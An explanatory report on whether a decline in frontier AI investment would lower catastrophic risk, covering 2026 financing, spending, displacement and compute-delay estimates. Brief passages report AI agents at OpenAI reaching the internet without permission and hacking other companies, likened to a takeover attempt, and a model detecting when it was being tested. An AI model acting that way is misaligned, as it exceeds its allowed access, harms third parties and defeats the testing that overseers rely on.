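# Would less investment in frontier AI reduce catastrophic risk?

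## What is a decline in AI investment, and how could it affect catastrophic risk?

Frontier developers are organisations, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. They need very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house the chips and electricity to run them. The money comes from investors, lenders and customers, and companies like Google also use large profits from their older businesses. *Oracle shares slide as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* (Ajmera and Singh, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that spending by the largest cloud companies will exceed $1 trillion by 2027.

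Some of the people who study these systems fear that they could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the probability of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If such estimates are anywhere near right, the effects of a decline in investment matter. Frontier developers that can raise and spend less might build less. Or other companies, governments or open-model groups might build what the frontier developers gave up, perhaps with less care and out of public view.

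### Valuation, financing and spending

People use "AI investment" to mean three different things. Valuation is what investors think a company is worth. Financing is the money the company raises by borrowing or selling shares. Spending is what it pays for chips, data centres and staff, and is the only one of the three that directly adds computing hardware. Spending on long-lived assets, such as chips and data centres, is called capital expenditure.

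The three can move in opposite directions, as they did at Oracle, an American software company that builds data centres for OpenAI and others but is not a frontier developer. Oracle's shares fell 56%, from a peak of $345.72 in September 2025 to about $151 in late June 2026, according to International Business Times' *Oracle Shares Slip Again as AI Spending Concerns and Tech Selloff Continue* (2026). But its capital expenditure rose by 162% to $55.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. Oracle (2026) reported in its annual results that its operations brought in $32.0 billion that year, $23.7 billion less than its capital expenditure, and that it raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion from new shares.

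Oracle's share price fell partly because the company was spending more, so the fall could be mistaken for a decline in investment in AI data centres. The shares dropped by as much as 17% in December 2025 after Oracle added $15 billion to its spending forecast, according to Cyprus Mail's *Concerns over AI bubble grow as tech stocks take a bruising* (2025). Ajmera and Singh report that they fell another 12% in a day the following June, when the company announced about $70 billion of net capital expenditure for the coming year.

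A low share price can still eventually affect spending, because a company must sell more shares to raise the same amount. Oracle planned to sell $20 billion of new shares, which would have taken about 58 million shares at the September peak and about 132 million at the late June price. At the lower price, existing owners would give up more than twice as much of the company. In September Oracle (2026) announced that it had nevertheless completed the sale, had added 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the quarter, and had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs (the chips on which developers train and run AI systems) since the end of May. Even a general fall in share prices need not stop a company from raising money. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $91 billion from its stock-market debut in November 2026, during a sell-off that had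 cut the combined value of seven large technology companies by more than $4 trillion.

A decline in AI investment would affect catastrophic risk if financing fell far enough to force a cut in spending. Share prices may fall before that happens, but they may also fall without leading to it.

### From money to risk

Developers use chips both to train new systems and to run finished ones for customers. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous essayist who opposes a pause in AI development, argues that only two basic forces drive AI forward: Moore's law, which is the long-run improvement in chips, and the growth of investment. Of these, only investment can change quickly, so on this account a loss of funding would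 slow progress sharply. The account leaves out better algorithms, which get more from the same chips, and the possibility that AI systems will take over much of the research. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), an OpenAI Foundation board member who co-invented a training method that made ChatGPT possible, expects that shift to speed up progress greatly within a year or two. If he is right, a developer could get further on the same budget.

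A cut in capital expenditure first slows the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, and the stock itself shrinks only later, if at all, because large data centres take years to build and their chips keep working after the funding stops. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's 2025 essay, *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, points out that AI companies can cut training and research at short notice, while the far more expensive data centres that serve customers need years of use to pay for themselves. A slump would therefore leave a glut of cheap computing. Ellen conceded the point in reply and expected the chips to stay useful for at least three years.

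More capable systems could do more harm in two ways. One is misuse, where a person uses a system to do damage. The other is loss of control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. There were early examples of both in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes Anthropic's model Mythos as able to hack at the level of a nation state, which is a danger in the wrong hands. It also recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and, in July, began to hack other companies. Christiano argues that the attack on one of these companies, Hugging Face, followed almost the same arc as an attempted AI takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

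These writers were alarmed before 2026, and neither episode came close to a catastrophe. But the episodes make it easier to believe that more capable systems can do more damage. They don't show how much risk another billion dollars of spending adds, and the available estimates are judgements. Christiano estimates roughly a 50% chance of an AI takeover if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and he hopes they will do better. His estimate depends on how carefully people build AI as well as how much they build.

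### When the work moves

Displacement is development that one developer gives up and another carries out as a result. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) describes how this usually happens when a company chooses to slow down. While it holds back, its rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. In a slump, many developers run short of money at the same time, so a rival that wants to take on the abandoned work may be unable to fund it.

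The displacement rate is the share of the abandoned development that reappears elsewhere, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). To get from there to risk one also needs the hazard per unit, meaning the catastrophic risk added by a given amount of development in a given developer's hands. Suppose a developer gives up an amount of work *D*, with hazard per unit *h*, and a share *r* of it reappears with developers whose hazard per unit is *H*. Then

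change in risk = *r* × *D* × *H* − *D* × *h*

and risk falls only if *r* × *H* is smaller than *h*. Take 100 units of work, a hazard of 1 per unit and a displacement rate of 0.4. If the new developers are exactly as careful as the old one, risk falls by 60. If they are two and a half times as hazardous, nothing changes, and if they are four times as hazardous, risk rises by 60. The sum is crude, since real dangers may not add up unit by unit: a single system past some threshold might be enough. But it shows why a fall in development at one company does not settle the matter.

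The same amount of AI development is plausibly much more hazardous from some developers than from others, and the hazard plausibly also depends on who is ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, remarks in *AI #197* that some of the new abilities AI will gain could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models (those whose makers don't release the underlying files) did not have a large lead. He was writing about AI and code-breaking, and did not apply the point to a decline in investment.

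Failures can also change the average character of the remaining developers, because some kinds fail more often than others. This is called a selection effect. Suppose two developers are the same size, but the careful one has a hazard of 1 and the other has a hazard of 3. If the careful one goes bankrupt and nobody takes over its work, the average hazard rises from 2 to 3, but the total falls from 4 to 3. The total could rise again if the survivor expands.

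Visibility is how much regulators, evaluators and the public can learn about what a developer is building. It is limited even at companies that let testers in. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe. Outsiders know even less about a developer that invites no testers and publishes nothing. If work moves to such a developer, outsiders may think it has stopped.

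### Why investment falls

Disappointing revenue is the most familiar cause of a decline. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* cites the investor Harris Kupperman, who calculated in 2025 that the industry would need $160 billion of revenue a year for at least a decade to break even on that year's capital expenditure. That was more than ten times its revenue at the time. He later doubled the figure because AI data centres go out of date so fast. Revenue has grown a great deal since then, but so has capital expenditure.

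Higher borrowing costs can stop a company from investing even if its customers are satisfied. CoreWeave, for example, rents out AI computing and has borrowed heavily to build it. The yield on its bonds due in 2031 was almost 18% in November 2026, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Few data centres could earn enough to justify new borrowing at that rate. Companies with large cash flows are much less affected than companies that depend on loans.

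In a general recession, customers and investors cut back in every industry, including AI. Investor campaigns urge shareholders to sell or refuse AI shares on ethical grounds. Selling a share on the stock exchange transfers it to another owner and takes no money out of the company, so a campaign reduces financing only if it lowers the price at which the company can sell new shares or persuades investors not to provide new money. New laws can slow AI development, make it more expensive, or forbid some of it. A legal limit applies to every developer in the country, regardless of wealth, but not to developers abroad.

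Real declines combine these causes. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the sell-off that began in October 2026 to debt, inflation, new tariffs and the prospect of tougher regulation.

### A slump as a cause and as evidence

Investors might also lose confidence because the technology has stopped improving. That kind of slump is evidence that dangerous systems are further off, regardless of how much the lost funding slows development. A slump caused by high interest rates may slow development just as much without providing that evidence.

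To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an observer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 40% if current methods keep working and 10% if they stall, and thinks a stall is 20% likely. The overall chance is then 34%. If AI shares collapse and the observer decides that a stall is now 50% likely, the overall estimate falls to 25%. So far, the observer has learned something about the risk, but the collapse hasn't reduced it. If the lost money also slows developers down, the 40% might fall to 30%, and that reduction would be an effect of the slump. Crediting the slump with the whole drop in the estimate would overstate how much it reduced the risk.

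Share prices do give some information of this kind. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Matthew Yglesias (2026) observes that people who fear AI and people who celebrate it agree that it will be enormously powerful, and that the investment advice he has received from those who fear it was mostly to buy. A fall in prices could mean that investors have stopped believing this, but it could equally mean many other things. The share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 60% in 2022, the year that ended with the launch of ChatGPT.

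Weak revenue is an especially unclear sign of technical progress, since customers may be slow to adopt systems that are improving quickly. In thezvi's *AI #193*, the analyst Samuel Hammond puts adoption among the 500 largest American companies at only about 50%. The same issue reports that OpenAI was struggling to raise funds. Even so, technical progress did not appear to have stalled. Anthropic had added a warning to its share prospectus that it might imminently reach its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to the same issue. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not quite a forecast. But *AI #194* reports that a study that same month from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, also led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, though thezvi thought some of them had overreacted.

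The two roles can reinforce each other. Another commenter on Ellen's essay describes a loop in which models stop improving quickly, investors hold back, developers cut costs, and the models improve even less. By the second cycle, it would be hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the technology and how much from reduced investment.

### Four views of a slump

Some people think a slump would lower the risk by giving the world more time to prepare. Christiano's view is close to this. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance it would need to slow down later, but he means a deliberate slowdown, not a market crash.

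Others expect a decline in investment to matter little. Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm that Ellen quotes, argued that cheaper computing would mainly hurt investors, while founders would keep building at lower cost.

A slump might also shift AI development to worse developers. Ellen similarly worries that the researchers who remain after a crash, with cheap chips and no managers pressing them for products, would invent designs that need far less computing power.

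Ellen's main claim, however, is political: a crash would leave the AI companies short of money and public sympathy, and therefore easier to restrict.

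## Has investment in frontier AI begun to fall?

By early December 2026, valuations had fallen a long way and then partly recovered. Financing had fallen for companies that depend on loans, and OpenAI was struggling to complete a share sale, but Anthropic had just carried out the largest stock-market listing in history. Spending was still growing, though a little more slowly than analysts had forecast.

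### Valuation

Nvidia's shares and the Nasdaq Composite, an index made up largely of technology companies, both reached record highs on 6 October. Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that by 20 November the Nasdaq had fallen 17.9% and Nvidia 47.5%. The S&P 500, which covers large American companies in every industry, had fallen 11.6%.

Nvidia's fall exaggerates the loss of confidence in AI, because the company was also going through a scandal over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Bomey cites a report that American regulators were investigating its accounts. Its business was still growing, and it had just raised its revenue forecast for 2027. By 3 December the shares had recovered to $150.57, about a fifth above their November low but still some 37% below the record, according to *Nvidia Aktie* (2026). Oracle's shares have fallen further,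 to about $103 in overnight trading on 4 December, 70% below the peak of September 2025, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have held their value better than these suppliers. OpenAI cut the valuation in its share offering by about 11%, from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. That was below the $2 trillion some investors had talked of a few months earlier, but well above its May valuation of $965 billion. The shares reached $115.10 on the first day of trading and fell below $83 within a week. By 3 December they were 45% above the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

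### Financing

In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion, but at the end of October it cut the target to about $20 billion, having raised less than half of the original amount. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) attributes the cut to some investors reducing their commitments as AI shares fell. On 1 December, Exame (2026) reported that OpenAI had kept the sale open to give investors more time and had moved its stock-market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027. OpenAI also plans to borrow, but it has no official credit rating, which makes affordable loans hard to get (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

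This is a fall in financing, but it is small compared with the money OpenAI already has. The company raised $122 billion earlier in the year and ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

Anthropic's sale raised far more than OpenAI was seeking, although published figures for it differ by almost $40 billion. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) counts only the shares in the initial public sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* adds $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately to other companies. The banks running the public sale then used an option to buy 147 million more shares, so Anthropic (2026) gives a total of $119.5 billion in its closing announcement. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, and Anthropic received about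 $117.6 billion before fees. The $91 billion in The Standard's report leaves out the private sale.

The private sale is weaker evidence of investors' confidence than the public one. Its buyers were Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other companies that make chips or sell computing, so they stand to gain when AI developers have money to spend. But orders in the public sale came to nearly seven times the shares on offer, while technology shares were falling. OpenAI cut its target by $10 billion, which is less than a tenth of what Anthropic received. For these two developers together, the sell-off has so far coincided with more financing.

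Lenders have been more cautious. *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI-related borrowing on global debt markets fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Borrowing varies a lot from month to month, so the comparison may overstate the change. The drop came before share prices peaked, so the later fall in share prices cannot have caused it. Mills also reports that JPMorgan was tightening its lending, and that about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-centre campus had recently come under stress.

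The price of credit default swaps, which insure investors against default, rose too. At the end of October, insuring $10 million of debt for a year cost about $84,000 for Alphabet, $175,000 for the chip designer Broadcom and $267,000 for SpaceX (Singh, 2026, *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?*). Reuters reported that swaps on Alphabet, SpaceX, Oracle and CoreWeave had all reached record levels by 25 November. Record prices do not necessarily prevent borrowing. A premium of 0.84% a year would not stop Alphabet from borrowing, whereas CoreWeave's bond yield of almost 18% does keep it out of part of the market.

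Some data centre owners have put off raising money. DayOne, a Singapore company whose largest customer is TikTok's owner, paused a listing that could have raised $5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans* (2026). Firmus abandoned a large listing in Australia in October, and AirTrunk postponed one in Singapore until 2027.

### Spending

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). That quarter ended before the sell-off began, so the figure does not include any effect of the sell-off on spending. The companies will publish their accounts for October to December in early 2027, and until then the evidence consists of plans and forecasts.

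Spending forecasts still point upwards. NDTV Profit (2026) describes an early-November report from Jefferies, an investment bank, which projected that capital expenditure by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would exceed $1.04 trillion in 2027. Jefferies also warned that rising borrowing costs could end the boom sooner. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports similar estimates from the credit-rating agency Moody's, which expects those four companies plus Oracle and CoreWeave to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

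There are some signs of slower growth. Grace Peters (2026) reports in *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر* that three of the largest cloud companies spent less in the third quarter than analysts had forecast. Analysts were still raising their estimates for the next twelve months, but by the smallest amount since late 2023. Yet many people expected a slowdown before the sell-off. Read reports in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that in July the bank UBS expected growth in the big cloud companies' capital expenditure to slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. The Moody's estimates also imply growth of roughly 25% in 2027. The two forecasts cover different groups of companies, but they give no sign that the sell-off has lowered expectations for 2027 by much.

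Even CoreWeave, whose shares fell by more than 40% in a month, has not cut its spending. It spent $14.5 billion in the third quarter, up from $9.4 billion in the second. On 10 November it raised the lower end of its spending forecast for 2026 by $2 billion, to $37 billion, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026).

Developers have cancelled some data centres, but probably not because of the sell-off. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter, which ended a week before share prices peaked. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. Neither sum translates directly into lower spending, because a project's value covers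 several years of building and some of these projects may go ahead later or elsewhere. Local opposition can make projects harder to finance, though, because American banks now look closely at local support and permits before they lend.

The first announced cut by one of the largest AI cloud companies may still come. PYMNTS reports that 52% of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one of these companies to announce lower capital expenditure within six months.

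| | Earlier | Latest | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Valuation** | | | | |
| Nasdaq Composite | Record, 6 Oct | 20 Nov | −17.9% | Bomey |
| Nvidia shares | Record, early Oct | 3 Dec | about −37% | *Nvidia Aktie* |
| OpenAI, valuation sought | $1.4tn, Sept | $1.25tn, 1 Dec | −11% | Exame |
| **Financing** | | | | |
| OpenAI, sum sought | $30bn, Sept | $20bn, 1 Dec (not complete) | −33% | Exame |
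| Anthropic, sum raised | $65bn, May | $117.6bn, Nov | +81% | Anthropic |
| AI-related debt issued in the month | $113bn, June | $23bn, Sept | −80% | Mills |
| **Spending** | | | | |
| Five large technology companies, latest quarter | $105.8bn, 2025 | $230.4bn, 2026 | +118% | PYMNTS |
| CoreWeave, quarterly | $9.4bn, Apr–June | $14.5bn, July–Sept | +54% | CNA |

### How long a fall in financing takes to reach spending

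A company that can no longer raise money on good terms can often keep spending for a year or more, and its contracts may oblige it to. According to Moody's, the five largest American cloud companies had $2.8 trillion of commitments in mid-2026 that mostly do not count as debt. About $1 trillion of that was for data-centre leases that had not yet started. Singh reports that by the end of October Meta's future commitments had reached $825 billion and Alphabet's had passed $1 trillion. These payments fall due over many years, regardless of the companies' share prices.

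Building times add to the delay. Connecting to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Buyers have already reserved nearly all the AI memory chips that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. Dagens PS reports that Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2027 to open on schedule.

These shortages may weaken the effect of a fall in financing. Suppose a company has the money to build 100 data centres but can get power and permits for only 60. If it loses a quarter of its money, it can still pay for 75, so it still builds 60. It builds fewer only when it can no longer pay for 60. Real companies won't fit this exactly, because delays also raise costs, but this is one reason the first $10 billion of lost funding may reduce construction less than the tenth $10 billion.

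The largest companies can also pay for most of their building themselves. Free cash flow is the money that a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and $18.6 billion at Microsoft. The five companies that PYMNTS studied spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its own spending, so the other four fell short by about $50 billion between them. If each of those four had spent only what its operations earned, the five companies' combined capital expenditure would have been about $180 billion, which is 22% less than they actually spent but still 70% more than a year earlier. Even with no outside financing, their spending would have stayed above its 2025 level, as long as their customers kept paying and they used the cash for building rather than dividends.

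Companies could cut spending much sooner if they wanted to. Only 16% of the fund managers in the Bank of America survey wanted companies to increase capital expenditure, the smallest share since May 2020, and executives may decide to please investors by cancelling planned spending that is not yet under contract. The delay depends on how long executives resist this pressure as well as on how long their companies' money lasts.

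### Who is exposed first

Companies with large debts and little income of their own have the least time. CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September. In the third quarter it made an operating profit of $207 million before net interest costs of $846 million, according to CoreWeave (2026). The company says it will not issue unsecured bonds (bonds with no asset or contract behind them) at current yields, and it relies on customers instead. They have signed contracts that should bring in $132.5 billion, lenders accept those contracts as security, and customers were due to pay about $9 billion in advance within three months. CoreWeave expects to need less than $5 billion of additional capital through 2027, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges* (2026).

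This makes CoreWeave less fragile than its bond yield suggests, provided its customers, including OpenAI, can pay. OpenAI also has a contract worth about $300 billion with Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to fulfil it. In total, OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, or close to $190 billion a year if spread evenly over four years. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. Those figures come from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify them (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*).

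Share prices fell in line with this exposure. In overnight trading after the report, CoreWeave's shares fell 7.1% and Oracle's fell 4.7%. Microsoft's fell only 1.7%, although Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and earned 11% of its latest quarterly revenue from OpenAI.

OpenAI probably has at least a year before a shortage of new money would force deep cuts. Its latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion, and at that rate $130 billion would last nearly two and a half years. The loss includes shares given to staff, which cost no cash, but it leaves out much of the increase in computing bills still to come. TechCentral.ie reports that investors have questioned how firm OpenAI's spending commitments are, since some are not binding. If OpenAI dropped those, it would save cash, and the cut in spending would appear first at the companies building data centres for it.

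## How much would less money slow frontier AI, and would progress catch up later?

If a frontier developer stopped increasing its purchases of chips for two years, it would probably fall five months to a year behind. The delay would be about five months if researchers kept finding better algorithms at the usual rate, and about a year if their progress slowed as much as the growth in chips. Developers could make up some of the lost time afterwards, but mainly by using chips that manufacturers had kept producing during the slump.

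### What the money buys

Frontier developers spend money on computing power (compute) and on researchers who find algorithms that need less compute for the same performance. These two inputs multiply, so a developer with twice the compute and algorithms that need half as much can train a model that would once have taken four times the compute. Researchers call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts data as a third input.

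Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for experiments, training and inference (running finished models), and a shortage of any of these could slow progress. A developer that orders fewer chips may therefore find fewer improvements to its algorithms.

New algorithms also seem to save more computation on large models than on small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on small language models in which all the innovations tested cut the computation needed by a combined factor of about 8, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the past decade. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language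 models use. If gains depend this much on scale, a developer whose models stop growing will get less out of each new idea.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this dependence into a formula. Let *A* be the quality of algorithms and *E* the compute that goes into experiments. Then

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

where λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If compute then grows half as fast, so do algorithms, and so does METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time.

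They tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms and differ only in compute. In both families, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same straight line on a logarithmic scale, although it levelled off a little at the top. This supports the link between compute and performance, but it doesn't test the assumption that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does.

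### How fast the two inputs grow

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and that this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Developers achieved the faster rate partly by training for longer. In a 2025 conversation, Epoch researchers Sevilla and Edelman put the growth at only 2.5 to 3 times a year, excluding longer training runs. They also said xAI had trained its Grok 3 model on about 80,000 chips from a cluster of 100,000 to 200,000. A developer short of money might therefore keep enlarging its training runs by using more of the chips it already has. Epoch AI thought developers could keep up the fivefold pace this way for another year or two.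 They could do so only for a while, because it would leave fewer chips for customers or experiments.

Epoch AI expected the growth of compute to slow even without a slump, because each increase takes longer to build than the last. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a new data centre takes one to two years. At $300 billion of compute, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which is the time from planning a project to putting its model into use. Longer lead times also slow investment decisions, because investors prefer to see the return on one step before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimated that, with longer lead times, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, instead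 of around 2030 on the old trend.

Going from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035 requires average growth of about 1.5 times a year. If Epoch AI was right, a slump that cut growth to 1.5 times would bring forward a slowdown that was coming anyway, and comparing it with the old trend would exaggerate the slump's impact. But lead times can vary. xAI built the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI allowed that the effect could be about half as large. The predicted slowdown had not yet appeared in spending by autumn 2026.

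Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more:

| Source | Improvement in algorithms per year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | Cites a 2024 study |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times (95% interval roughly 2 to 37) | Growth in time horizon that compute does not explain |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2 to 400 times, median about 10 | Pairs of models with equal ability and different compute |

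*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this method as quite unreliable because there was little data. About 3 times a year fits all three estimates, but none rules out a much faster rate.

### The delay from a two-year slowdown

Suppose a developer's compute normally grows 2.2-fold a year, or 4.84-fold over two years. If a slump cuts growth to 1.5-fold a year for two years, compute grows only 2.25-fold. The developer then has less than half the compute it would have had (4.84 ÷ 2.25 = 2.15). Compute normally takes about a year to grow 2.15-fold, so the developer ends up about one year behind trend.

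This can happen even if purchases don't fall. A developer that grew from 100 chips to 220 in one year, then bought 120 more in each of the next two years, would end up with 460. That is 2.1 times the 220 it had when its purchases stopped growing, slightly less than in the example.

Better algorithms make up part of the shortfall. If they improve 3 times a year regardless of the slump, effective compute normally grows 2.2 × 3 = 6.6 times a year. At that speed a factor of 2.15 takes

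log(2.15) ÷ log(6.6) = 0.41 years

or about five months. But if algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute, from 3 times to about 1.8 times a year, the developer falls behind on both inputs and the delay returns to about a year.

| Growth of compute for two years | Algorithms keep improving 6 times a year | 3 times a year | 2 times a year | Algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
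| 1.5 times a year | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | up to 12 months |
| None | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months | up to 24 months |

In the milder slump, the delay depends less on the rate of algorithmic progress than on whether that progress slows when compute growth does. Raising the rate from 2x to 6x a year changes the delay by less than three months, while assuming that algorithmic progress slows with compute growth adds about seven months. The last column gives upper limits because algorithmic progress would take time to fall to its new rate. A developer whose stock of chips has stopped growing could still run experiments on them, and would keep finding improvements for a while, though more and more slowly.

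Researchers could also make up for some of the missing chips. In one version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, OpenAI's staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year during a slowdown, and halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That would shorten a one-year delay by only about a month, and a developer in a slump may not be able to keep hiring at that pace.

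Over longer periods the delays become much larger. Using OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute, which slowed after about 2028, they projected that models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. These dates are outdated because they assume a time horizon that doubles every seven months, whereas *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a doubling time of four to seven months. But more distant milestones are still delayed more, because developers make more of the progress towards them at the slower rate. A permanent fall in growth therefore causes a delay that lengthens every year, whereas a two-year slump delays progress by months.

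### Is AI unusually sensitive to investment?

Zvi Mowshowitz expects a financial crisis in AI to have at most a modest effect on when dangerously capable systems arrive. A commenter on an essay by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argued that the effect could be large. The commenter wrote that AI progress comes from exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which requires investment and the supply of new researchers to keep growing exponentially too. By contrast, a shortage of money would hardly have held back the iPhone, because Apple had more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to invest it.

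Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought much of the coming growth in compute would result from money already spent. Cuts to capital expenditure now might not take effect for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. The reader found this persuasive and no longer thought that lower investment and weaker progress would reinforce each other enough to slow AI greatly.

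They agreed by the end that the length of the slump matters most. If money returns before the finished data centres run out, developers may hardly notice the gap. Todd acknowledged in the same exchange that the case for a short gap has become weaker in one respect, because companies now pay for much more of their compute with debt. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, still thinks the technology can thrive while the companies financing it falter.

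Forecasts from November 2026 fit Todd's timing. Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian arm of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that data centres already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028, but that projects planned for later were at greater risk. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Both were discussing political opposition to data centres after the midterm elections, but the same building schedule would determine when a shortage of money took effect. If a developer lost 30% of one year's additions, its compute would grow by a factor of 1.84 that year instead of 2.2. With algorithms improving by a factor of 3 a year, the loss would cause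 a delay of about one month.

Other predictions of a crash's effects are rougher. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, says a burst bubble might leave models in 2031 with as little as a third of the compute in an optimistic projection, where compute grows 200 to 400 times. At that pace, compute triples in roughly a year. A contributor to *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change* expects significantly longer timelines if the bubble bursts completely, which might leave no more "free money" for training new models.

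The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. "Modest" fairly describes a five-month delay, and even a one-year delay for someone who expects dangerous systems in the 2030s. But for someone who expects them in 2028, a year might be half the time remaining.

### What earlier slumps interrupted

AI research has been through two long funding slumps, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British research council that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and the government withdrew most of its support. DARPA, the American defence research agency, also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s. The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and many of the companies failed.

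Grants, companies and jobs disappeared, but a smaller number of researchers carried on. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM. Processors kept getting faster because people were buying computers for other purposes, so later AI researchers benefited from hardware their field had done little to pay for.

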